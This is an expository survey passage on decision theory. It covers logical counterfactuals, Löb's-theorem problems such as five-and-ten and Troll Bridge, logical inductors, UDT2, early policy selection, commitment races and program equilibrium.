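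Yudkowsky and Soares object similarly to CDT, because a CDT agent imagines a different act while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine a person whose decision function returns one-boxing, which is possible as long as the person could have had a different function. So part of the dispute is about whether "my algorithm" refers to one fixed function or to whichever function the agent happens to run.

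In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss one definition based on graphs and another based on proof search. Dai would rather condition on the algorithm's output, and other writers would avoid impossible suppositions altogether.

### Setting a node in a graph

In the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, one node represents the output of the agent's algorithm, and arrows run from it to both the act and the forecast. The agent sets this node to "two boxes" and recomputes everything downstream, which gives an expected payoff of $11,000. No contradiction appears because the graph treats the output as a variable with two possible values, and the calculation doesn't include checking the chosen value against the algorithm's code.

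The difficult step is drawing the graph. Researchers can look for causal arrows with experiments and statistical methods, but nobody can run a trial in which a mathematical function returns a different value. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, both calculators would show 7337, but it is unclear what they would show for 6288 + 1049. If adding one more still raises a sum by one, they would show 7338, and the change would spread through the rest of arithmetic. If every other sum stays as it is, they would show 7337 again, which breaks that rule of addition.

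MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the nearest world in which a true sum is false would have radically different mathematics, and therefore different laws of nature. He imagines a world without atoms, where nothing has any value. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to imagine an ordinary room with a different amount of money in a box, but they have no rule that keeps the change this small.

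Schwarz raises the same difficulty for decision algorithms. Suppose FDT returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent imagines FDT returning A in the first problem, it is unclear whether FDT would still return B′ in the second. If it would not, the agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other. Ranking whole policies helps with inputs to the same algorithm, since a policy specifies the response to every input, but it doesn't settle what happens to other algorithms that share some of that algorithm's steps.

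A graph with a single node for the act can also leave out relevant physical facts. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a computer that may overheat if it chooses an act that takes a lot of computation. The single-node graph leaves out the transistors that would produce the heat. Soares and Fallenstein think some graph could probably represent the overheating, but they don't see how to construct one in general.

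### How a proof can make an agent take $5

Proof search does not seem to require drawing arrows in a graph. The agent reads its own source code and a description of its world, looks for proofs of statements such as "if I output a, my utility is u", and uses the proofs it finds to choose its action. The "if" is the material conditional of formal logic, so the statement is false only if the agent outputs a and its utility is not u.

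*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the danger with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

This may be less safe than it looks because of the statement P: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

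1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because an "if" statement with a false antecedent counts as true.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning. According to Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P:

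$$\text{if}\ \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P,\ \text{then}\ \vdash P$$

Here ⊢ means that the system proves what follows, and □P means "P has a proof". So P has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. The argument is valid, and the agent never sees evidence against P because it never takes the $10. A proof like this is called spurious.

The agent's default rule makes it easy to fool. It could instead consider every provable "act implies utility" statement and take the act with the highest provable utility. It can then prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. It may still prove false-sounding statements about the $5, but they don't change its choice here. If the agent acts on the first proofs it finds, its choice depends on the order of the search. Short proofs lead it to take the $10 in this simple world, but the shortest proof can be spurious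 in a world that behaves identically and is harder to analyse.

Uncertainty about the world doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go wrong in the same way within that 95%.

### Conditioning on an output that the agent doesn't yet know

Dai introduced logical uncertainty to say what it means for an agent to condition on "I make this decision". He expected many problems from treating "I" as a basic term in the agent's model of the world, so he used the statement "source code S returns Y on input X" instead. While the agent is still working out what S returns, it can give positive probability to several outputs and condition on any of them without noticing a contradiction.

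Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether a mathematical statement is true. A logical inductor represents this uncertainty by simulating a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, and using each statement's price as its probability. The prices change as the traders learn and as the inductor finds proofs.

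Dai's agent conditions on its output instead of intervening on it, so it also revises its beliefs about whatever would explain that output. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* illustrates the general difference with two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much less certain. A conditional probability corresponds to the first sentence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want something closer to the second.

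Conditioning also needs reliable estimates for acts that the agent rarely takes. A common remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε to gather experience of every act. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and normally takes one box, and the predictor foresees its normal choice but not its random ones. When a random draw makes the agent take both boxes, it will usually find $1,001,000. It learns that two-boxing pays more, and switches. From then on box B is usually empty, so a random draw of one box earns nothing while two-boxing earns $1,000. Random exploration is in effect a randomised trial, which measures causal effects, so the agent learns to follow CDT.

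The agent can get round this by deciding early whether to explore, when the predictor can foresee the decision, and by continuing to use its early estimates of what each act leads to. Those estimates then leave out anything the agent has learned since. One proposal tried to add only the part of the later information that gives no evidence about the act, using a technique related to differential privacy. Its author soon reported major flaws: the theorem and examples required a different quantity from the one in the construction, and the results depended heavily on which information the agent was given. In another design, traders predict what will happen after each possible act but earn money only on predictions about the act the agent takes. Its designers thought it would probably still produce spurious counterfactuals.

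### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem tests several of these proposals. *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the version for agents that search for proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's proof system, Peano arithmetic (PA), is inconsistent.

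The agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays off the bridge if it can prove nothing useful. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves C, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing yields something better, namely 10 or 0.
3. Crossing can't have two different utilities, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also check the computation by which the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
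4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off. That choice is understandable, since the agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reasoning is strange, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up when it ought to be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

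An agent that conditions instead of searching for proofs should be able to weigh the risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Eisenstat's probabilistic agent keeps its conditional probabilities defined by following a "chicken rule", which makes it immediately take any act it gives a probability of zero. Otherwise it maximises expected utility and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is the reason the agent crosses.

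Suppose this agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Crossing can't have had the higher expected utility, so the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it thought an explosion was, and it would still refuse if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001. This is a clear mistake in a way that the first agent's choice wasn't.

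Exploring at random doesn't help if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* defends counting it this way by comparing exploration with the chicken rule. An agent might take an act when its probability is zero, when its probability is below ε, or at random with probability ε. In each case, the agent takes the act in order to evaluate it, not because it has judged the act to be best. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop for good once it discovers the proof. This result is less secure than the others because the post omits the derivation. It also seems to require that the agent become certain of a statement as soon as it finds a proof, since otherwise traders who had made money betting on safe crossings could keep the price up.

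| Approach | Five-and-ten problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on a node for the output | takes $10 | crosses if the graph has no arrow from the output to the consistency of arithmetic |
| Searching for a proof that favours $5, with $10 as the default | takes $5 | no version worked out |
| Taking the act with the highest provable utility | takes $10 | doesn't cross |
| Conditioning, with a chicken rule | takes $10 | doesn't cross |
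| Logical inductor with exploration | can learn to take $10 | eventually stops crossing |

An agent that intervenes on the graph passes because it can accept C and still expect crossing to be safe. It uses the graph to estimate the effects of crossing, and that estimate need not match a conditional it has proved. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes this as an "easy" way to pass, open to any theory that uses any kind of counterfactual. It is easy because someone has already decided that the agent's output doesn't influence arithmetic. An agent could also pass by treating proofs more loosely, but the post's goal is an agent that crosses while giving probability 1 to whatever it proves.

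*Troll Bridge* also presents the problem as a better version of the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it would lead the agent to cross and would also cause the explosion. An agent that conditions on crossing treats crossing as a symptom of inconsistency and so doesn't cross, much as the naive EDT agent avoids smoking. This version avoids Garrabrant's complaint about such cases, because it doesn't depend on the agent mistaking itself for a random member of a population.

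One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replied with a chess analogy. A player might assume that making a certain move would show she had gone mad and would play the rest of the game badly. She might then avoid a good move for no reason except that she avoids it. She has to work out the move's consequences before she can judge whether it is mad. This is persuasive for chess, where the consequences of a move don't depend on why she makes it. But the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses, so the analogy shows that the agent's certainty is suspicious without showing what it should believe instead.

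A real computer can check only finitely many proofs, but this limit is not enough by itself to rule out arguments that use Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources.

Agents that reason about proofs seem to need something like the chicken rule, because without it they can reject an act simply by proving that they won't take it. But every version of Troll Bridge that defeats a probabilistic agent uses that rule or something close to it. Eisenstat's problem was originally a reply to one proposed solution, which compares acts by the lengths of proofs.

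### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition may be false, but it is not impossible, because some possible agents choose A.

Kocurek develops this suggestion in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my algorithm" can refer to the function the agent actually runs, or to whichever function it runs in the situation it is imagining. On the second reading, "my algorithm returns two boxes" is a contingent statement, since the agent could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that FDT still recommends taking one box, smoking, and staying in Damascus on this reading. The reading also suits humans, who rarely know what their decision procedure is.

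In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, the predictor responds to whatever algorithm the agent has. In the smoking lesion, the agent's algorithm doesn't affect whether it has the lesion. The two students who independently built identical agents are a harder case. If one agent had run a different algorithm, the other student would still have written the same design. So on Kocurek's contingent reading, supposing that one agent's output were different seems to give no reason to expect the other agent to change, and each agent should defect. FDT would then be hard to distinguish from policy-CDT.

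*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* proposes something similar, called "policy-dependent source code". When an agent considers a different act, it imagines that its code would have been different too, so the code and its output never conflict. The post's other alternative is to deny that there are facts about what would have followed from acts the agent doesn't take. Agents built on that view would probably still need a chicken rule, which would make them vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

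In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) starts from what the agent knows. A complete description of an agent and its world is consistent with only one act. Leong would erase some of that information until several acts are consistent with what is left, and then compare those acts.

The result now depends on which facts we forget. Suppose we know that an agent takes both boxes and that box B is empty. If we forget only the first fact, taking one box leads to $0 and taking both leads to $1,000. If we forget both facts but keep the predictor's accuracy, taking one box probably leads to $1,000,000. The choice of what to forget thus reproduces the dispute between CDT and FDT. In discussion of the post, a critic objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong admitted that a criterion for what to forget was missing, but thought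 it would be easier to justify comparing consistent situations than inconsistent ones. Troll Bridge also requires such a criterion. An agent that forgot the proof of C could weigh the risk and cross, but we would need a reason for it to forget that proof and not others.

An agent that knows exactly which function it runs, and stays certain of this whatever it supposes, still has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek thinks such certainty may be a reasonable assumption about an artificial agent with access to its source code. Philosophers have several theories for such cases. Some add impossible worlds and rank them by similarity to the actual one. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

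Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities can stay coherent when it supposes that its algorithm returns A, if the algorithm doesn't in fact return A. Under that supposition, the agent is certain that the algorithm returns A, but presumably also stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that it doesn't. This breaks the rule that an agent must be certain of anything its certainties imply. The objection matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's theorem, which assumes that probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

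Kocurek answers the charge of incoherence by separating the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's. Intuitionist logicians don't accept "A or not A" for every statement A. A theorist can describe an intuitionist who gives "A or not A" a probability below 1, where "not" has the intuitionist's meaning, and whose probabilities still obey the usual rules when those are stated with the theorist's "not". Similarly, an agent that supposes an impossible output can be imagining that some of its terms mean something different. But the agent still has to choose a reasonable reinterpretation from a vast number. Kocurek says this choice depends on context and accepts that part of the problem remains.

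### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

Even a perfect definition of "my algorithm returns a" wouldn't tell the agent what else changes with that output. Levinstein and Soares accept in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT also needs a notion of similarity. Without one, an agent could count only on exact copies of itself to choose as it does.

Matching outputs don't show that two systems run the same algorithm. A machine that cooperates with everyone gives the same output as an FDT agent that cooperates with its copy. But if the agent supposes that its own algorithm defects, it has no reason to think the machine would defect too. Requiring identical code would be too strict, because the calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares's example may differ in design and still compute the same sum.

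MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting someone's choice don't involve running their algorithm. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, or that the agent will struggle to leave behind a box painted in the agent's favourite colour. The predictor only needs to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. FDT would treat these cases only as correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this, as Levinstein and Soares do when the predictor looks at eye colour. MacAskill replied that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He is right that this narrows FDT's appeal, but it is not an objection for someone who thinks the eye-colour case deserves a different answer from the standard Newcomb problem.

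MacAskill also objects that FDT makes small physical differences matter too much. He considers a series of cases in which a lesion affects both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. With each case, the lesion's effect on the box works more like a predictor's reasoning, and at some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

A defender can reply that dependence comes in degrees. Let s be the agent's probability that the forecast would vary with the output of the agent's algorithm, and suppose that otherwise the boxes' contents are fixed. Compared with taking two boxes, taking one then gains an expected $1,000,000 × s and loses $1,000, so the agent takes one box if s is above 0.1%. The recommended act still changes suddenly at that threshold, but the values of the two acts change gradually with s, as they do in any expected-utility theory. This reply works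 only if there is a fact about whether the forecast would vary with the output, so that the agent can be uncertain about it.

MacAskill argues that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function, but if they use it as we do, the functions differ. If MacAskill is right, whether the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem would also depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

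The example is less damaging than the conclusion drawn from it. On either interpretation, one display determines the other, so supposing a different sum changes both. The agent needs a dependable translation between its own output and the predictor's, and a consistent change of sign doesn't remove that. The harder problem is that there may be too many translations. With a sufficiently contrived mapping, the agent's algorithm might match some process in the US economy, and supposing a different output would then change the economy too. MacAskill says the best response would be an account of physical computation that excludes such matches, but most existing accounts allow one process to run very many algorithms at once.

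An agent that conditions on its output doesn't have to settle whether another system runs the same computation. It only has to estimate how strongly its output is correlated with that system's behaviour, which it can do for copies, rough copies and foreign calculators. But conditioning also counts correlations that logical theorists wanted to exclude, including those that arise from lesions or the consistency of arithmetic.

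### Work in 2025

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes progress on the neighbouring problem of when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time. Earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong observed that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents do tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

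Their results are compatible with Eisenstat's. Armstrong's point is about an agent's trust in its future self, while in Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem makes a probabilistic agent certain about an act it won't take. An agent might therefore have good reason to keep its decision theory and still lack a sound way to evaluate the acts it rejects.

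## Why would an agent choose an algorithm?

The two walkers who followed the same umbrella policy by different algorithms did equally well, because nothing in their world depended on how they reached a decision. In a 2010 message reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the algorithm does matter. Omega simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ computational steps and fills box B only if the simulated agent decides within that time to take only box B. The agent itself can think for $10^{200}$ steps before it chooses, without penalty.

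| When the agent decides | Its policy | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| within $10^{100}$ steps | one box | $1,000,000 |
| later | one box | $0 |
| within $10^{100}$ steps | two boxes | $1,000 |
| later | two boxes | $1,000 |

The quick one-boxer and the slow one-boxer have the same policy, so a theory that ranks only policies must give them the same value, although one earns a million dollars more.

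Dai's companion problem rewards an agent for being hard to predict. Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it take one. Omega has spent $10^{100}$ steps, using every shortcut it could find, on predicting the choice, and has put $1 million in every box except the predicted one. The agent has $10^{100}+10^{50}$ steps in which to choose. It gets nothing if Omega can predict its choice. But if the choice comes from a calculation that Omega could neither finish nor shorten, Omega can only guess, and the agent's expected payoff is $999,999. No box is inherently better than another, so the payoff depends entirely on the calculation behind the choice.

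### Which problems are fair?

Updateful and updateless theories each have their own notion of a fair problem. A third notion extends these two by also letting payoffs depend on the agent's algorithm.

| What the payoff may depend on | Example outside the narrower classes |
|---|---|
| what the agent does, given what it has actually observed | (narrowest class, which includes Newcomb's problem) |
| what it would do after any observation | counterfactual mugging |
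| how it computes its choice | Dai's two problems |

Daniel Hintze used such classes to compare theories in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). One theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well and on some where the other does badly. Doing well means having the higher expected utility before the problem begins. Hintze argued that TDT dominates CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

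This progression can't lead to a theory that does best in every problem where payoffs depend on the algorithm. For any algorithm G, there could be a problem that pays $1,000,000 to every agent except those running G. Another problem could exclude any rival algorithm H in the same way, so G and H each do worse than the other in one of the two problems. An agent can't avoid this by rewriting itself if the environment checks the code it started with, as the researcher does in retro blackmail. Demski and colleagues give similar examples of unfair problems, such as ones that punish an agent for running on the wrong kind of processor or for being written in C++ instead of Python.

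Dai's problems seem less arbitrary than these because they reward speed or unpredictability, which an agent can have without giving up its aims. A theory of algorithm choice therefore needs a restriction that allows such problems but excludes those that penalize an agent merely for running a particular program. No one has yet stated that restriction precisely.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Gary Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent ends up with less money because it has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning in general terms about how the agent decides.

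1. The agent simulates the predictor in full and learns what she forecast.
2. It now gives that forecast a probability of 1, whichever act it supposes, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.
3. The predictor can work out that an agent with this much power will reason this way, so she leaves box B empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

An agent without enough computing power to finish the simulation would still treat the forecast as depending on its choice, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000.

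Running the simulation has the same effect as looking into a transparent box. UDT1.1 handles transparent boxes by leaving OBS = x out of its probabilities, but this doesn't help here, because the agent learned the forecast by calculating it rather than observing it.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev. The model uses two proof systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that whatever PA proves is true. The predictor searches ZFC for proofs about the agent's choice, up to a fixed length. The agent searches PA without that limit. It looks first for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the act named in the first proof it finds.

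If box B is full, PA can prove this by tracing the predictor's finite computation. The agent then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, PA can prove that too. The best payoff the agent can prove is then $1,000, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

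The result changes if the agent and predictor swap proof systems. The agent's search is now the limited one, and the predictor can trace it in PA. Since ZFC can prove that PA is right about such searches, the agent finds a short proof that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore takes one box and gets the million. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles* develops Jessica Taylor's idea for an idealised version, which replaces the limited searches with oracles that answer questions no ordinary program can settle.

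A commenter on Slepnev's model noted that the losing agent can't prove the predictor's proof system consistent, so perhaps it is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent proves "one box yields $0" and doesn't prove "one box yields $1,000,000". I think the inability to prove consistency is a weak excuse, because it depends on the choice of proof systems. A logical inductor with enough computing power learns to trust stronger proof systems, which leaves only a difference in computing power.

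There must be a limit to how much a weak predictor matters, though. A predictor could be one line of code that always forecasts two boxes, and no agent could gain by one-boxing against it. An agent has a reason to one-box only if the forecast would respond to something the agent does, such as deciding early enough for the forecast to depend on the decision.

### UDT2

Dai's UDT2, from January 2011, began with a similar problem between two players. UDT1 agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once. A must decide within $10^{100}$ steps, and B has vastly longer. While working out the consequences of each of its own moves, B is likely to simulate A and so prove what A's move is. B then treats A's move as fixed and defects.

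Dai thought A should instead turn itself into a program K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit. If B proves that A becomes K, B can easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. B therefore does best by becoming K, even though it knows what A has done.

In UDT2, the agent's options are the programs it could become, and it also considers how long it spends before becoming one. It pauses its reasoning at intervals and compares the programs by its current beliefs. In the notation used for the other theories, with S for the agent's present source code and $P_t$ for its beliefs at time t, this comes to something like

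$$T_t=\underset{T}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_j U(o_j)\,P_t(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j\mid \mathrm{true}(S\text{, on input }x\text{, becomes }T\text{ at time }t))$$

The agent then returns $T_t(x)$. One of the candidate programs is "keep thinking and ask again later", so the agent also decides when to stop thinking.

UDT2 might also solve the numbered-copies problem without an instruction to ignore the number until the end. Each copy considers becoming the program "A on 1, B on 2". If it believes that doing so makes the other copy more likely to do the same, both can become this program and collect the money. They still need the same way of choosing between this program and "B on 1, A on 2".

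Dai specifies very little of UDT2. The beliefs $P_t$ come from the same "mathematical intuition" that he left open in UDT1. He doesn't say how often the agent should pause or how it should estimate the effects of its own delay. He finds it "plausible" that A would choose K, but K is one of many programs that differ only in details such as the time limit. He thinks UDT2 solves Agent Simulates Predictor and his own two Newcomb variants but gives no derivation. When he reposted the idea, he added that he was "not very happy with it". Most comparisons call UDT2 updateless, but this is also partly a guess, since the agent ranks programs using the conclusions it has reached by time t.

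### A digit of pi as the coin

Omega can also run the counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for the $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, so a policy of paying has the same expected value as it had before the coin toss in the original version. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, paying just loses $100.

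An ordinary prior is certain of every logical truth, so it is already certain of the digit before the agent has seen or calculated anything, and a UDT1.1 agent with this prior refuses to pay. To pay, the agent must also be updateless about logic, which means ranking policies by beliefs from before the calculation, even though those beliefs give some probability to possibilities the calculation has ruled out.

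We can fairly easily imagine not knowing a distant digit of pi, because so little else depends on it. Suppose Omega's offer instead depended on whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent that knows the answer would have to set aside much of the rest of number theory to reason as if it didn't. An agent that set aside enough knowledge to pay when the offer depends on whether 1 + 1 = 2 would give up money for the sake of worlds in which arithmetic is different.

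### Choosing a policy from early beliefs

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed that an agent should think for a short time, choose a policy, and then use the policy to decide how to act on everything it works out later. His agent uses a logical inductor. Let $P_n$ be the inductor's probabilities after n rounds of reasoning, and let f(n) be a much smaller number of rounds, such as log n. Leaving out some occasional random exploration, the agent computes

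$$\pi_n=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ E_{f(n)}(U\mid \text{my policy is }\pi),\qquad a=\pi_n(P_n)$$

Here, a policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and returns an act. With f(n) = log n, an agent that reasons for a million rounds picks its policy after about 14 rounds.

The agent pays in the mugging over pi if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) rounds. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it does well if it picks its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the choice. If the predictor fills the box whenever she gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and expect about $1,000,050. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent does best to one-box every time. The agent refuses to pay in evidential blackmail, as policy-EDT does.

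Another of Demski's examples shows how early an agent may have to choose. A programmer wants an agent that plants flowers, and she runs its code only if she can foresee that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. To choose planting for this reason, it must pick its policy before its beliefs imply that it exists. If its builder gives it sense data or axioms about itself from the start, it may never have the chance to choose that early.

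Demski called the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it should be updateless about, and the method gives no guidance on how to choose f. A slower-growing f handles easier digits of pi, but the agent takes longer to reach good policies. The method also fails Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing, because the agent eventually finds the proof that stops it from crossing. When Paul Christiano asked how the method differed from UDT2, Demski answered that his version could be defined precisely and was only "mostly updateless". He said he knew of no problem where his version should succeed and UDT2 should fail.

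In a later discussion of the post, Richard Ngo suggested using even earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto replied that adding levels protects better against learning something harmful, but leaves more to a very early chooser that may decide foolishly. He thinks the trade-off has no general solution, because avoiding it requires already knowing which information to use. By then Demski thought it better in principle to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that was too updateless could give up control to entities we don't think exist, while one that updated too much could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason similarly.

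Demski and colleagues argued in 2025 that a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are basically arbitrary. They want an agent to act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it, and they illustrate this with another mugging. Omega picks a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads.

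Suppose the practice tosses put the probability of heads at 95%. In version A, Omega pays if the agent would have given up the $10 after seeing those same tosses. Paying is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses. It pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving up the $10, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. For each unit of prior probability, paying on one more possible set of tosses brings in 0.5 × 100 = $50 and costs at most $10, so the agent pays regardless of which tosses it saw.

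UDT1.1 gets both versions right from a single prior, using the practice tosses as evidence exactly when Omega does. To do the same with the results of calculations, an agent needs to know what counts as an observation when it only thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues suggest treating its whole list of beliefs as the observation. But at any finite time, a logical inductor gives probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be too long to be in the set. Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian logical induction" adds rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues think it solves this problem but leaves others open, including how the agent should condition on its response to a belief state too large for it to reason about directly.

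### Commitment races

Choosing early is riskier when other agents can do it too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. A driver who visibly commits to keep going before the other decides can expect the other to swerve. Both therefore want to commit first, perhaps before learning anything about each other, and if both commit, they crash. LessWrong writers call this a commitment race.

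An updateless agent can decide in advance not to give in to such tactics, so it might seem immune. Suppose it thinks that a proportion r of drivers are opportunists, who find out its policy and keep going only if it would swerve, and that the rest keep going no matter what.

| The agent's policy | Against an opportunist | Against a committed driver | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerve if the other is committed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
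| never swerve | 4 | 0 | 4r |

The agent should never swerve if r is above 1/4. But if two agents both start with r above 1/4, they both adopt this policy and crash, even though each can see that the other is committed. An agent that updated on the other's commitment would swerve and avoid the crash, but it would also give way to every opportunist.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues more generally that an agent's prior determines how far it lets its acts depend on what it learns about others. The agent must decide this before it knows whether learning about them will help, so agents with different priors may choose policies that work badly together. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this doesn't determine which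 responses the earlier self should want. The driving example supports him, since both agents follow their priors correctly and nothing in updateless decision theory requires them to start with a lower r.

Choosing an algorithm doesn't automatically help either. Demski expects games between his policy-selecting agents to change sharply if the agents use different functions f, because one agent then fixes its policy earlier in its reasoning than the other does.

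### Programs that read each other

Dai's program K resembles the programs studied in the theory of program equilibrium, where each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then plays the game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes Oesterheld's 2019 program, the ε-grounded FairBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move.

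When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another. With ε = 0.01, the chain averages 100 runs, counting the real one, and ends with a run that cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each earlier run copies the next one's move, so both players cooperate and each get 2.

Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with probability q instead. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used earlier, the player who switched expects

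$$1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

This is 1.02 for a program that always defects and rises to 2 for one that always cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two FairBots are in equilibrium. However, a FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, interviews Oesterheld about how to avoid this, and about the rival approach in which programs search for proofs about each other.

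Program equilibrium doesn't require a new decision theory. The players submit their programs before the game, and each submission causally affects what the other program does, so even a CDT player has a reason to submit a FairBot. Dai's agents have no submission stage. They are already running when the problem begins, and others may already be reasoning about them, so each must work out for itself that it should become K.

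### When an agent keeps its own decision procedure

A decision theory is in a sense inconsistent if agents who follow it would rewrite themselves to follow something else. CDT is inconsistent in this way when an agent can rewrite itself before someone predicts its choice. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.1 and UDT1 avoid this under some conditions, though they present the results as mathematical sketches.

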